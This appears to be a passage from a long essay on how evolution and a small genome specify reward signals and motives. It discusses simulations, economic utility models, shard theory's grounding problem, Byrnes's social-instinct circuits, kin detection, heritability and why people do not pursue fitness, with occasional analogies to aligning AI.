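Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the design. Agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has two neural networks. The *evaluation network* rates how good the agent's current situation is, and its weights never change after birth. The *action network* determines where the agent moves, and its weights change with experience. If the rating rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. An agent's genes hold the weights of its evaluation network and the starting weights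 of its action network.

Ackley and Littman let survival and reproduction select the agents, without scoring them. An agent that ran out of energy or met a predator died, and one that had stored enough energy could reproduce, with occasional mutations. An agent born with an evaluation network that rated being near food as bad would learn to avoid food, and would probably starve before it could pass on that preference.

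Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The small gap between the first two suggests that selection on inherited goals added only modestly to survival time in this world.

Early in a run, nearly all agents shared the genes for rating food as good, while the genes for initial behaviour varied. Later, the genes for approaching food became uniform and those for rating it varied more. Ackley and Littman interpret this as the Baldwin effect. Once agents approached food from birth, they no longer needed to learn to do so, and a less accurate rating did little harm. Inherited rewards could therefore drift away from fitness because inherited behaviour had made them less important.

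Batali and Grundy point out that these agents had an easy task, because their evaluation networks received signals for health and energy, the two quantities that determined which agents survived and reproduced. In Batali and Grundy's own simulations, agents received only a binary code for one of 16 situations and had to evolve an evaluator that identified the good ones. Each situation added +1, 0 or −1 to fitness, and agents moved between situations by taking one of four actions. In one world, the correlation between reward and fitness rose to just over 0.7 after 200 generations, where 1 is a perfect match.

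Some of the remaining errors were useful. From situation 12, an agent could reach situation 13, which was harmful, or situations 14 and 15, which were neutral. One evolved evaluator rated situation 14 almost as highly as a beneficial one, which trained the agent to go there instead of to situation 13. Other errors drew agents towards a limited set of situations, so they had less to learn. But in some worlds learning brought no advantage, and agents did better by inheriting their behaviour.

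*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) combines reinforcement-learning agents with a simplified form of evolution in a simulated environment.

### Models from economics

Economists describe choice with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and model people as choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Several economists have asked which utility function natural selection would favour, which is close to asking which reward signal it would favour.

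*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers individuals who choose repeatedly between options whose odds they do not know. Suppose one lake yields five fish every day, and another yields ten or none with equal chance. Both average five. If a family can eat only so much, a day with five fish might add 0.008 to the expected number of children and a day with ten only 0.010. The first lake then adds an average of 0.008 a day and the second 0.005. A fisher who inherits these values as a scale of satisfaction can find the better lake within weeks by averaging how satisfying the catches are, while someone who compared numbers of children would need many lifetimes. Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb based on such a scale, with no beliefs about probabilities, leads to the best evolutionary outcome whatever the odds. Conversely, any rule that does so for all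 possible odds must behave as though it used this scale.

In Robson's account, people get utility from fish, but that utility still accurately measures expected offspring. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) assumes less about the individual. People who reasoned perfectly from correct beliefs would need only a desire for descendants, but people who misjudge how their actions lead to descendants do better with a direct desire for intermediate goods such as food. The model also explains why utility can depend on conspicuous options that a person does not choose. For example, a girl will find it harder to skip dessert when the pudding is on the table than when it is in a shop across the city, although the choice has the same consequences for her health. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution could favour such seemingly dysfunctional motives.

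In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assume that happiness has upper and lower bounds, and that a person cannot tell two plans apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. The bounds alone would do no harm, because any range of outcomes can be squeezed into them. But when sensitivity is also limited, it matters how happiness increases with outcomes.

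Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, a person can only notice differences of at least 0.01, and a season's harvest can range from 0 to 100 baskets of food. If happiness rises evenly with the harvest, each basket adds 0.01, so plans that differ by less than one basket feel the same.

Now suppose instead that the person is happy (1) if the harvest reaches a target and unhappy (0) if it does not. Expected happiness is then the chance of reaching the target. Let harvests vary by chance around each plan's average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two baskets, and set the target at the average of the best available plan. That plan succeeds half the time. A plan that averages *d* fewer baskets, where *d* is small, succeeds with a probability of about

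0.5 − (0.4/2) × *d* = 0.5 − 0.2*d*,

because the height of the bell curve at its centre is 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. The difference reaches 0.01 when *d* is 0.05, so the person can now tell plans apart when they differ by a twentieth of a basket. The same limited feelings have become twenty times more sensitive.

The target works only if it is set at the right level. If it were six baskets above the best plan's average, even that plan would reach it only about once in 750 seasons, and every plan would feel equally hopeless. The target therefore has to rise when conditions improve. Rayo and Becker conclude that happiness should depend on comparisons with one's own past and with other people's success, because both show what is attainable. After a few good years, the same harvest then becomes less satisfying, although it contributes as much to fitness as before.

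These models show which utility function would work best under their assumptions, but none shows that selection produced it. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson overlooks several relevant ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary work, and that including them would give a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

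### Sudden desire for salt

An inherited reward signal can depend on the state of the body as well as on the stimulus. A food pellet, for example, is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to one that has just eaten. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed how quickly such a signal can change what an animal pursues.

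Researchers taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that caused a severe salt shortage in their bodies, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found salt this strong unpleasant.

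The rats had to learn the link between the lever and salt, since their ancestors had never encountered that lever, but they inherited the tendency to value salt when their bodies were short of it. They combined the two immediately, even though approaching the lever had never led to anything good.

The simulated animal in the hungry and thirsty grid could not have done this. It stores a separate estimate for each situation, so if it had never been thirsty, it would have to build its estimates for thirst by trial and error. The result also doesn't fit a simple account in which a reward signal only strengthens whatever led to it, because the lever had only ever been followed by something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge infer that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is when the animal meets it, using what the cue predicts and the body's current state.

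This lets a short inherited specification affect a wide range of behavior. The genes need to specify only a response to salt and a way to adjust it when salt runs low, and learning attaches that response to objects, places and habits. Salt is an easy case, however, because the tongue detects it from birth, and abstract or social rewards have no such detector.

### The length of a reward specification

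In the grid simulations, choosing one of 3,240 reward functions takes less than 12 bits. The animal using it has to learn 864 estimates, one for each combination of 36 squares, two states of hunger, two of thirst and six actions. Four inherited numbers are enough to guide this learning, and the estimates differ from one animal to the next because food and water are in different places. A genome would also have to specify the machinery that detects thirst, which the 12 bits do not include.

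Human reward circuitry must be far more elaborate. In an online reply to the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Byrnes guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for an adult's desires, such as a liking for a particular brand of chocolate, river or neighbour. Miller had criticized shard theory for treating human values as too much of a blank slate. Byrnes also disagreed with the theory's description of the reward circuitry as "crude", because he thinks it is intricate in its own way.

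An uncompressed 50-character line of code takes about 400 bits, so five thousand lines would take two million bits, or a three-thousandth of what the human genome can hold. The reward circuitry could therefore be many times longer than Byrnes guesses and still fit easily in the genome. But his figures are rough impressions, not measurements, and lines of code are an imprecise way to measure something a growing brain has to build.

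By the same conversion, a billion-line list of an adult's desires would take 400 billion bits, more than 60 times the genome's capacity. A million-line list, at the low end of Byrnes's range, would take only 400 million bits, about a fifteenth of that capacity. Length therefore cannot be the only reason that genes do not contain a full list. The girl's list includes her grandmother's rice pudding, which did not exist while selection was shaping her genes.

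## How genes can attach motivation to things the brain has not yet learned

Unlike the grandmother's rice pudding, mothers, siblings, rivals and death were part of life in every generation of our ancestors, and people have strong feelings about all of them. According to Premise 4, genes cannot specify even these feelings directly, because a newborn's brain does not yet contain the concept of a sibling or a rival. The *grounding problem* is the question of how genes fixed before birth can attach reward to a concept the brain forms only later.

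A larger genome would not solve this problem. If an adult has 100,000 concepts, specifying one takes about 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. If the brain stores each concept as a pattern across a thousand neurons, naming those neurons at 37 bits each would take 37,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the human genome's capacity. But a 17-bit number identifies a concept only if the concepts have a fixed order, and brains do not form them in one. Which neurons come to represent "sister" depends on chance and on what a child sees, hears and does. Because this is not yet determined at conception, a genome of any length would lack the right 37,000 bits.

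### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, one of the two researchers who proposed shard theory, used this problem in 2022 to argue against his earlier assumption that genes could act on values directly, for example through a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about helping a friend. He changed his mind after comparing the genome with a programmer who wants an AI to care about trees. The programmer may expect the AI to learn what a tree is, but cannot know before training which of the AI's circuits will hold that concept.

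Turner starts from the claim that a concept such as death belongs to a person's learned model of the world. Death has no colour or smell of its own, so people can recognize it only through what they have learned. He adds that this model is probably in the cortex, which probably starts with random connections, as Byrnes also thinks. If so, nobody could predict which neurons will represent death, or how. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.

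To make people fear death directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that becomes active only when a person thinks about death. That circuit would have to connect to the neurons that represent death, and genes cannot specify which neurons those are. Turner concludes that genes cannot build such a circuit. The same reasoning applies to circuits that detect thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, being scammed or having lower status than someone else.

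The argument does not apply to sense organs because their nerve cells grow in predictable places. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, and the detector could trigger a reward. Turner therefore infers that people inherit only fairly simple learning machinery, including settings such as how fast each region learns. He thinks the argument works without assuming that the cortex learns entirely from scratch, although that assumption makes it simplest.

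Premise 4 depends on what "directly" means. Nearly everyone develops neurons in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to edges, but Turner does not count these as directly specified, because he thinks they arise as the brain learns to process images. One critic found this distinction ill-defined and suggested treating the brain as a function *f*(*g*, *e*) of the genome *g* and the environment *e*. For any feature of the brain, such as how much a person cares about family, we can then ask whether changing *g* or changing *e* alters it more. By that measure, a motive could depend almost entirely on genes even if every child acquires it by learning, so Premise 4 could be misleading even if it is true in Turner's sense.

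Turner also framed his conclusion as a trilemma, in which at least one of these claims must be true:

1. Genes overcome the grounding problem by a method that people could also use to align AI.
2. Genes overcome it by a method that people cannot copy.
3. Genes cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting mental events.

He argues that genes cannot reach most such events. But the three claims are compatible, and one respondent thought that genes reach perhaps half of Turner's examples through rough proxies and that learning accounts for the rest.

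Turner first put the chance that selection had produced an elaborate circuit for detecting thoughts about other people below 4 percent. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about 8 percent to the claim that genes reach several interesting mental events. In late August 2022 he lowered this to 3 percent, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had attributed pecking to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman replied that, according to research on embryos, pecking develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling a behaviour innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops.

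Lehrman's reply is a good reason to look for the mechanism behind an inherited behaviour, but it is weak evidence about whether genes can target learned concepts. Oldfield mice raised by another species still dig escape tunnels, regardless of how their circuits develop. The move from 8 to 3 percent therefore seems larger than this evidence supports.

### Whether concepts have a usual place

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described the same puzzle on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He found it easy to see how evolution could make people like the smell of good food, because a smell is a chemical and genes can connect smell receptors to the neurons that release dopamine, which is involved in reward. But people also want good standing with others, which no sense organ detects. A large part of the brain has to combine many pieces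 of information to work out what is happening socially. Sutskever was convinced that evolution built in this desire, probably recently, but he knew of no satisfying explanation of how.

Sutskever speculated that genes might attach reward to activity at fixed locations in the brain, but then rejected the idea. Neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so neurons that work together on a task such as speech end up in the same region. These regions are in roughly the same place in most people, so genes might be able to target them by location. However, some children who have half of their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining hemisphere. Sutskever argued that if regions can move that far, evolution cannot have relied on fixed locations.

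The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised blindness as a similar difficulty. In people born blind, other senses take over the areas that normally handle vision, and Patel would be surprised if this removed their wish to be liked. Turner had already used blindness to argue against a more flexible idea, that genes specify a concept's position relative to other concepts. For example, edge detectors might always form in one area, shape detectors in another, and the concept of a person at a predictable distance from both. People born blind have a very different arrangement, so a circuit that relied on the usual relative position would miss the concept, and they would lose whatever concern for others the circuit provided. Because they do care about other people, Turner infers that no such circuit exists, or that it isn't an important cause of caring.

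These cases count against simple coordinates, but neither is decisive. The hemispheres are roughly mirror images, so an inherited location on one side could have a counterpart on the other. Surgery therefore tests the idea best for functions that normally depend on one side. Blindness changes what the visual areas do, but that alone does not show that the concept of a person has moved. One of Turner's critics pointed out that brains can differ physically and still recognize people by the same process.

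Visual perception varies with experience, even among sighted people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. Researchers who compared 16 societies in the 1960s found that American students needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw no illusion. The researchers suggested that growing up among rooms with square corners trains people to see it. This makes it less plausible that an inherited circuit depends on one fixed visual code, although the study tested how people interpret lines, not where the brain stores concepts.

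### Detectors that train a concept

A young bird's attachment to its mother suggests how genes could avoid needing an address. Baby geese *imprint* 13 to 16 hours after hatching. They become attached to a conspicuous object, nearly always their mother, and follow it around. Without their mother, they can imprint on another animal, or even on a boot or a box.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches a circuit that would do this. A simple detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like. A group of neurons elsewhere in the brain, which Byrnes calls a *Thought Assessor*, receives many learned visual signals and produces one output. During the critical period, the detector trains the assessor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, and the assessor keeps responding to that particular mother.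 Genes specify where the assessor's output goes, so they can attach a reward to staying close to her.

Suppose each sighting moves the assessor's score a fraction *α* of the way towards the detector's signal:

new score = old score + *α* × (detector's signal − old score).

With *α* at 0.2 and a signal of 1, the score for the mother's appearance rises from 0 to 0.2 after one sighting, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. When the critical period ends, *α* drops to zero. If a farmer's boots first appear on the third day, after the period has ended, their score stays at zero, even though the detector might have responded to them on the first day.

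The genes fix one end of the connection and learning determines the other, so the genes never have to locate the concept of a mother. Jacob Cannell, who proposed a general version of this idea in reply to Turner, calls it proxy matching. The inherited detector can be far cruder than the concept it trains, because it only has to favour the right concept over the alternatives at one stage of development, in the conditions where the animal normally grows up.

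Cannell applies this to several human motives. Inherited responses to faces, body shapes and other signs could train attraction to people, while another mechanism suppresses attraction to those familiar from childhood. Jealousy might need two steps. Attraction would first direct attention to one person, and detectors for smiles, eye contact and touch could then help the brain learn when that person is interested in someone else. Each case has the errors one would expect from crude detectors, such as attraction to pictures and anger at inanimate objects.

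Inherited detectors might also affect what children attend to, without themselves producing a fear or desire. According to a more recent account of the fear of snakes and spiders, humans inherit a tendency to notice the shapes of these animals, which makes them more likely to learn to fear them. People once commonly thought that humans inherit the fear itself.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory, describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that learns to tell where someone is looking without any built-in concept of gaze. The model starts with a detector for one object making another move. Hands are often what moves objects, so the detector's signals teach the model to recognize hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can combine hands with an inherited face detector to learn the direction of gaze. This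 ability is useful because following another person's gaze helps in learning from them.

Turner accepts that genes can work this way but argues that imprinting leaves the grounding problem unsolved, because the eye can detect a mother-like shape. He could not think of a proxy that would reliably train a concept such as "someone is cheating me". This is a fair challenge to Cannell's more ambitious examples, for which he suggests plausible proxies without showing that the brain uses them. The challenge matters less for parents, siblings and mates, who have given off detectable signs in every generation.

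Imprinting also has two possible explanations, which differ on what the bird wants. In one, the detector helps the brain pick out a learned representation of the mother, and motivation then attaches to that representation. In the other, the detector produces reward directly, and the bird learns whatever concepts help it get more. Turner's co-author Quintin Pope favours the second for most human values. Byrnes's sketch fits the first better, since the inherited detector can stop training the assessor while the bird keeps following its mother. Both mechanisms could operate in the same animal.

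### Recognizing a sibling

People face a similar problem with siblings. Helping a brother or sister can increase a person's fitness, and having children with one usually reduces it, but no sense organ detects shared genes. In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, working with Tooby and Cosmides, tested how people recognize their siblings.

The researchers proposed that the mind computes a single estimate of relatedness, a kinship index, for each familiar person. They looked for two cues that would have been reliable in ancestral conditions. One is seeing your own mother care for the other person as a newborn, which is an excellent sign of kinship but one that only an older sibling can see. The other is how long two children live together while growing up, which is less reliable but also available to the younger sibling.

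They then compared people's exposure to each cue with three outcomes: how much people helped a sibling, how repelled they were by the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was. Both cues predicted all three outcomes. People who had seen their mother care for the newborn showed strong responses regardless of how long they had lived with the sibling. Among people without that cue, responses were stronger the longer they had lived with the sibling.

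The three outcomes are very different, so their dependence on the same cues supports the idea of one underlying estimate. The idea that familiarity simply makes people fonder of each other explains the pattern less well, because familiarity here goes with more help but less sexual interest. But the evidence comes from comparing people's histories with their answers and behaviour, so it does not identify a circuit or show how much of the mechanism is inherited.

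An inherited mechanism may have to rely heavily on earlier learning. For example, a child can use the cue of its mother caring for a newborn only if it already recognizes its mother. Something like imprinting could teach the child to recognize her first, just as recognizing hands comes before following gaze in the computer model. Genes could then build on learned concepts in stages, as long as each stage produces a signal at a predictable place.

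The mechanism fails when its cues are misleading, as with siblings raised apart, or with the unrelated kibbutz children who lacked sexual interest in one another. Those children knew they were not siblings, so the motive seems to have followed the cues rather than their concept of a relative. This supports Turner's claim that genes do not locate such a concept. Genes may not need to, because in ordinary families the cues produce nearly the same motives that a direct connection to the concept would.

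### Bodily signals

Jan Kulveit, another critic of Turner's argument, thinks Turner makes the problem look harder than it is by starting with the cortex. Organisms regulated themselves long before any had a cortex. Even those without nervous systems find food, avoid danger and reproduce, so selection had already produced circuits for many of the states that matter to fitness. When larger brains evolved, these older systems remained and supplied them with *interoception*, information about the state of the body.

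Kulveit combines this with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to make certain predictions come true. A brain that learns to predict its bodily signals will form concepts partly because they help it do so. If the sight of a threatening man with a knife makes the heart race, the brain's model of such men comes to include the racing heart. Imagining such a man can then produce some of the same reaction. The motive needs no separate connection to the concept, because the concept formed partly to predict the body's response.

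Hunger works the same way. In Kulveit's account, the genome in effect fixes the prediction "I am not hungry", and the brain learns which objects and actions make it true. This is consistent with the rats that suddenly wanted a lever they associated with salt when their bodies ran short of it, because a change in the body immediately changed the value of something they had learned about.

The proposal works best where the body already has a response. The body has an older system for regulating salt but none for social standing, so the proposal still has to explain what causes the first blush or racing heart when other people disapprove. Turner conceded that he should have discussed the older circuits, but he doubted that they make love of family any easier to specify and asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. Kulveit's example of the armed man shows that thoughts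 can cause bodily reactions, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't explain how the connection formed.

### Inherited examples

An alternative is to select a concept by its behaviour instead of its location. Suppose a genome encoded rough pictures of ten trees. Once the brain had matured, some process could present the pictures and find the neurons that respond to them most strongly. Those neurons would represent trees, wherever they were in the brain. The critic who suggested this meant the pictures to stand for any set of conditions that the right concept satisfies better than others do.

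Picking out a concept this way takes very little storage. If each condition ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 17 conditions would be enough to pick one concept out of 100,000. Ten black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 dots would take about 10,000 bits without compression. The conditions do not have to define the concept exactly. For death, they might include that it follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act.

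Pope objected that ideas of death differ too much between cultures, and that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and is not a long sleep. If people inherited a fear of the concept, children should become afraid soon after acquiring it. He thinks people fear death simply because it would prevent nearly everything else they want. The critic replied that some features of the concept are the same everywhere, since even people who believe in ghosts agree that the dead have less influence over the living world. But he conceded that people might fear death because they fear other things.

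Turner's main objection was that illness, unconsciousness and powerlessness are learned concepts, so conditions that mention them face the same grounding problem. Conditions based on pain or simple shapes would avoid this, but they might not single out death. The proposal also needs a process that can present inherited examples to a mature cortex and compare the responses, and its proponent did not describe one. He expects the genome to specify only a few things this way.

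### How a desire for approval could arise

Sutskever asked how genes could make people care about social standing. Byrnes had already proposed an answer that combines several of these mechanisms in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He thinks the desire to be liked and admired is innate because young children show it before it brings them any obvious advantage. Adults also want admiration from people who can do nothing for them. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than to learn the same about an obscure official who could help his career.

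His proposed mechanism has four parts. The first is inherited detectors that respond to signs of other people, such as faces, voices and the way people walk. They are in the steering part of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. When any of them responds, it switches on a general signal that another person is present.

The second is learning by prediction, as with the gosling's assessor. If a spider startles a girl, neurons elsewhere learn to predict the startle from whatever she is thinking at that moment. Later, the word "spider" or a dark corner of the basement can make her uneasy. In the same way, the signal for another person can switch on when she is only thinking about someone.

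Attention is the third part, and it determines what the predictors learn. If the girl is daydreaming about a song when the spider appears, simple association could leave her afraid of the song. But the spider seizes her attention, so she is no longer thinking about the song when the predictors learn. Byrnes thinks the steering part can also change how fast the predictors learn, reducing the rate to zero when her thoughts are not about what her senses are detecting.

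The fourth part gives the steering circuits information about someone else's feelings. Throughout childhood, predictors learn to translate the girl's own experience of stress or pleasure into signals that those circuits can use. When she notices another person, her attention shifts away from her own body for a fraction of a second, and her cortex represents the feelings she associates with that person. The same predictors translate these feelings, so her steering circuits receive a signal that someone else is stressed or pleased.

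A circuit for compassion and spite could then use this signal. In simplified form,

reward = *F* × *A* × *P*,

where *P* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, *A* is how much seems to be at stake, and *F* is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If a friend is crying, *P* might be −1, *F* 0.8 and *A* 0.5. The reward is then −0.4, so the girl feels bad and wants to help. If a rival is crying and *F* is −0.8, the reward is +0.4, and she feels satisfaction.

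The desire for approval follows from when the circuit operates. The detectors respond strongly to eye contact, and when the girl's grandmother looks her in the eye, she is probably thinking about the girl. Any pleasure the girl senses in her grandmother at that moment is therefore likely to be pleasure with the girl. Over many such moments, the girl learns to want her grandmother to think well of her. This might be one reason she wants the pudding at her grandmother's table. Her genes could produce the desire for approval without specifying approval, standing or her grandmother.

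*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's effects into four streams, which Byrnes calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation rewards. Byrnes argues that compassionate people need not also be the keenest for approval, even though the circuit is shared, because the balance depends on which encounters trigger the circuit. Someone who reacts only to strong signals such as eye contact will mostly learn to seek approval, while someone who also reacts to a distant voice will learn more compassion. He expects thrill-seekers to lean towards approval but has not checked.

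Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention and the reading of other people's feelings, and much less sure of the particular circuits. The strength of the evidence follows the same order. Asterisk reports that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, which suggests that selection shaped these regions in particular detail. Circuits in the mouse hypothalamus also make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. In fruit flies, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different parts of a learning centre, so a brain can train many assessors separately. These findings fit the general design, but none tests the formula for compassion or the explanation of approval, and the essay describes the details of the theory as far from validated.

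Experiments on rats show how hard it is to test whether an animal is responding to another's feelings. Rats will free another rat from a trap, but only when they are on friendly terms with it. This looks like compassion that depends on friendship, but Byrnes notes that rats may squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and that hearing the squeak could itself be rewarding. In that case, the rat would not need to represent the other rat's feelings.

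The theory also allows inherited social reactions only to what other people seem to feel. The steering part has its own signals for pain or excitement, but none that it could connect with another person's thought about something like a saxophone. A social instinct that responded directly to someone's beliefs, whatever feelings went with them, would be evidence against the theory.

A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* asked why the brain does not learn to escape painful sympathy, either by disconnecting "she is in pain" from its own concept of pain or by avoiding the thought altogether. Frequent contact with people might prevent the disconnection by constantly retraining the predictors. The commenter inferred that someone who saw no human faces for months could lose some sympathy, which is testable, though the experiment would be unethical. A commenter on *Social drives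 2* argued that a desire for approval can keep people enforcing a norm once others approve of it, but cannot explain how the enforcement began. Byrnes answered that social patterns can first arise from non-social causes.

Another disagreement is about whether people want social status itself. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that evolution did give people this abstract long-term aim, and that they use their own intelligence to work out what status means in each environment. In *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much*, Byrnes argues that no genetic mechanism could be specific enough to do this. In his account, people want approval in particular encounters, and status usually brings it. People could become attached to digital friends that always flatter them, and so pursue approval at the expense of status. That would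 be easier to explain if status was never the inherited aim.

Premise 4 is therefore right that genes cannot connect a reward to a learned concept by specifying where the concept is in the brain, but wrong if it means that genes leave the choice of goals to experience. Inherited detectors, bodily responses and the timing of learning can make it very likely that a child will love its parents, avoid its siblings as mates and want other people's approval, although experience determines who those people are and what they approve of.

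### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller objects to shard theory on the basis of twin studies, which associate a substantial part of the variation in political attitudes, religiousness and other values with genetic differences. He argues that if genes supplied only crude reward signals and people learned everything else from experience, it would be hard to explain why such specific values run in families in a way that upbringing does not account for. The objection belongs to an old tradition that includes William James, who argued in 1890 that people are intelligent because they have more instincts than other animals.

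Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twin share their upbringing to the same extent, a simple estimate of heritability is

2 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and *r*₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is 40 percent. The formula uses no information about how the genes have their effect.

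Turner and Pope can therefore reply that genes may act through the settings of the learning process, such as how strongly a reward signal responds, how fast a brain region learns and how readily a child attends to other people. Suppose a child's love of rice pudding is *s* × *n*, where *s* is an inherited sensitivity to sweetness and *n* is the number of puddings the child has eaten. If every family serves the same number, genetic differences explain all the variation in love of pudding, so its heritability is 100 percent, although no gene refers to pudding. If some families serve it weekly and others never, the heritability falls without any change in the genes.

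Political values could become heritable in a similar way. A person who inherits a strong reaction to threats may find some arguments more persuasive than others, and someone who learns quickly from disapproval may keep the values of their community. Byrnes suggests that heritability rises with age because people gradually choose companions and activities that suit their reward signals, and those choices could also shape their politics. Miller also took shard theory to imply that genes shape the brain mostly before birth. Byrnes, who does not speak for that theory, replied that inherited reward signals change as the body develops, as sexual desire does at puberty.

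This reply removes the contradiction, but it is compatible with almost any level of heritability, so it explains little until someone identifies the settings. Large differences in a single drive are more informative. Some psychopaths seem to have almost no desire for admiration, although they understand other people well enough to manipulate them. Byrnes contrasts this variation with learned habits that nearly everyone acquires, such as scratching an itch with fingernails. He concludes that genes control the strength of a specific drive, which requires more inherited detail than a general setting for learning speed.

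A more direct test, suggested in response to Turner, would be to look for genetic variants with isolated effects. If a variant altered how people felt about power and had no other effect on their behaviour, the genome would have fine control over that motive, however indirect the mechanism. Pope accepts that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power, and thinks the important question is how. The test would be difficult because researchers would have to show that the variant changed nothing else, and a gene that affects how the brain learns is likely to affect many behaviours at once.

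## Does the small genome explain why people do not pursue fitness?

Inherited detectors can lead a child to care about parents, siblings and approving faces because each gives off signs that a detector can respond to. Fitness gives off no such sign, and hardly anyone pursues it. According to Premise 5, the reason people don't pursue it is the small size of the genome. This implies that selection would have produced people who want fitness itself if their genes had had room to describe it.

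An explanation of the gap has to show why people do not want fitness, and ideally also why they want sweet food, sex and approval instead. An account of how people came to like sugar may be correct and still not explain why they did not come to like fitness as well.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Genome size has four rivals, and several of the five explanations could be true together.

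| Explanation | Why people do not pursue fitness | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Genome size | A built-in model of fitness would be too long for the genome | Animals with more genome for each connection in their brains should come closer to pursuing fitness |
| Grounding problem | Genes cannot find the neurons that will come to represent fitness | Inherited motives should attach to things that the senses or the body can detect, however long the genome is |
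| Sparse feedback | Births are too few and too late to learn from | Animals rewarded only for fitness should do worse than animals rewarded for food and safety |
| Changed environments | Cues that used to accompany fitness no longer do | Behaviour should serve fitness well in ancestral conditions and badly in new ones |
| Selection's indifference | Motives that led to the same behaviour left the same number of descendants | Motives can differ from fitness even where behaviour serves it perfectly, and selection should favour fitness-seekers only where they behave differently |

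The last explanation needs an example. Two foragers find honey in a tree. One loves honey, and the other wants descendants and knows that honey helps to feed them. Both climb the tree, and if they always act alike, the genes behind the two motives spread equally well. Selection can separate them only where they make different choices. Let *d* be the share of decisions on which the motives disagree, *g* the proportion by which fitness would rise if the second forager's choices were better on every decision, and *c* the cost of the extra reasoning. The fitness-seeker's advantage is then

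*d* × *g* − *c*.

If the motives disagree on one decision in a thousand and *g* is 5 percent, the advantage is 0.00005 before subtracting any fitness lost to the extra reasoning. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, chance usually outweighs an advantage smaller than about that. If the extra reasoning lowered fitness by even one part in a thousand, the forager who loves honey would leave more descendants. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that selection could fail to remove a large difference in motives as long as it made little difference to behaviour.

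### A genome of unlimited length

If the human genome were long enough to list every connection in the brain, and cells copied it without errors, genes could build a concept of fitness into neurons at known places in a newborn's brain and connect it to reward. This would also avoid the grounding problem, because genes would not have to locate the concept among those the child learned later.

Yudkowsky considers such a design in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagines people who inherit the concept of fitness together with a library of strategies for achieving it. They would not need an appetite, because they would know people who starve have no children. They would investigate their surroundings because they knew this had helped their ancestors. If they learned that fatty food had become harmful, they would stop eating it, and they would have no reason to invent condoms or cookies. Yudkowsky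 thinks this design is possible in principle, and his explanation of why it never appeared does not involve a lack of space in the genome.

In his explanation, animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal without that ability cannot work out that eating sugary food in autumn will give it the fat to survive the winter and mate in spring, so selection favoured brains that made apples taste good. When our ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get what already felt good. That required a much smaller change to the brain than replacing all of its rewards with a single explicit aim.

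A programmer could make that replacement in one step, but selection works on variants that arise by chance, and a variant spreads reliably only if it helps its bearers as soon as it appears. At an intermediate stage, a person who had lost the appetite for food but inherited only half of the strategies might starve. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a brain with 19 of its 20 connections correct did no better than one with none correct, and an unfinished concept of fitness might be just as useless. A longer genome would have room for the finished design but would not make the unfinished versions any more useful.

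Quintin Pope gives a different reason in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Early humans never formed the concept of fitness, so an inherited tendency to value it could not have affected their behaviour, and selection could not have favoured that tendency. Selection did favour rewards that led people to value things they could learn about, such as food and companions. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if the same rewards also led people to value fitness once biologists had described it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of its body at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

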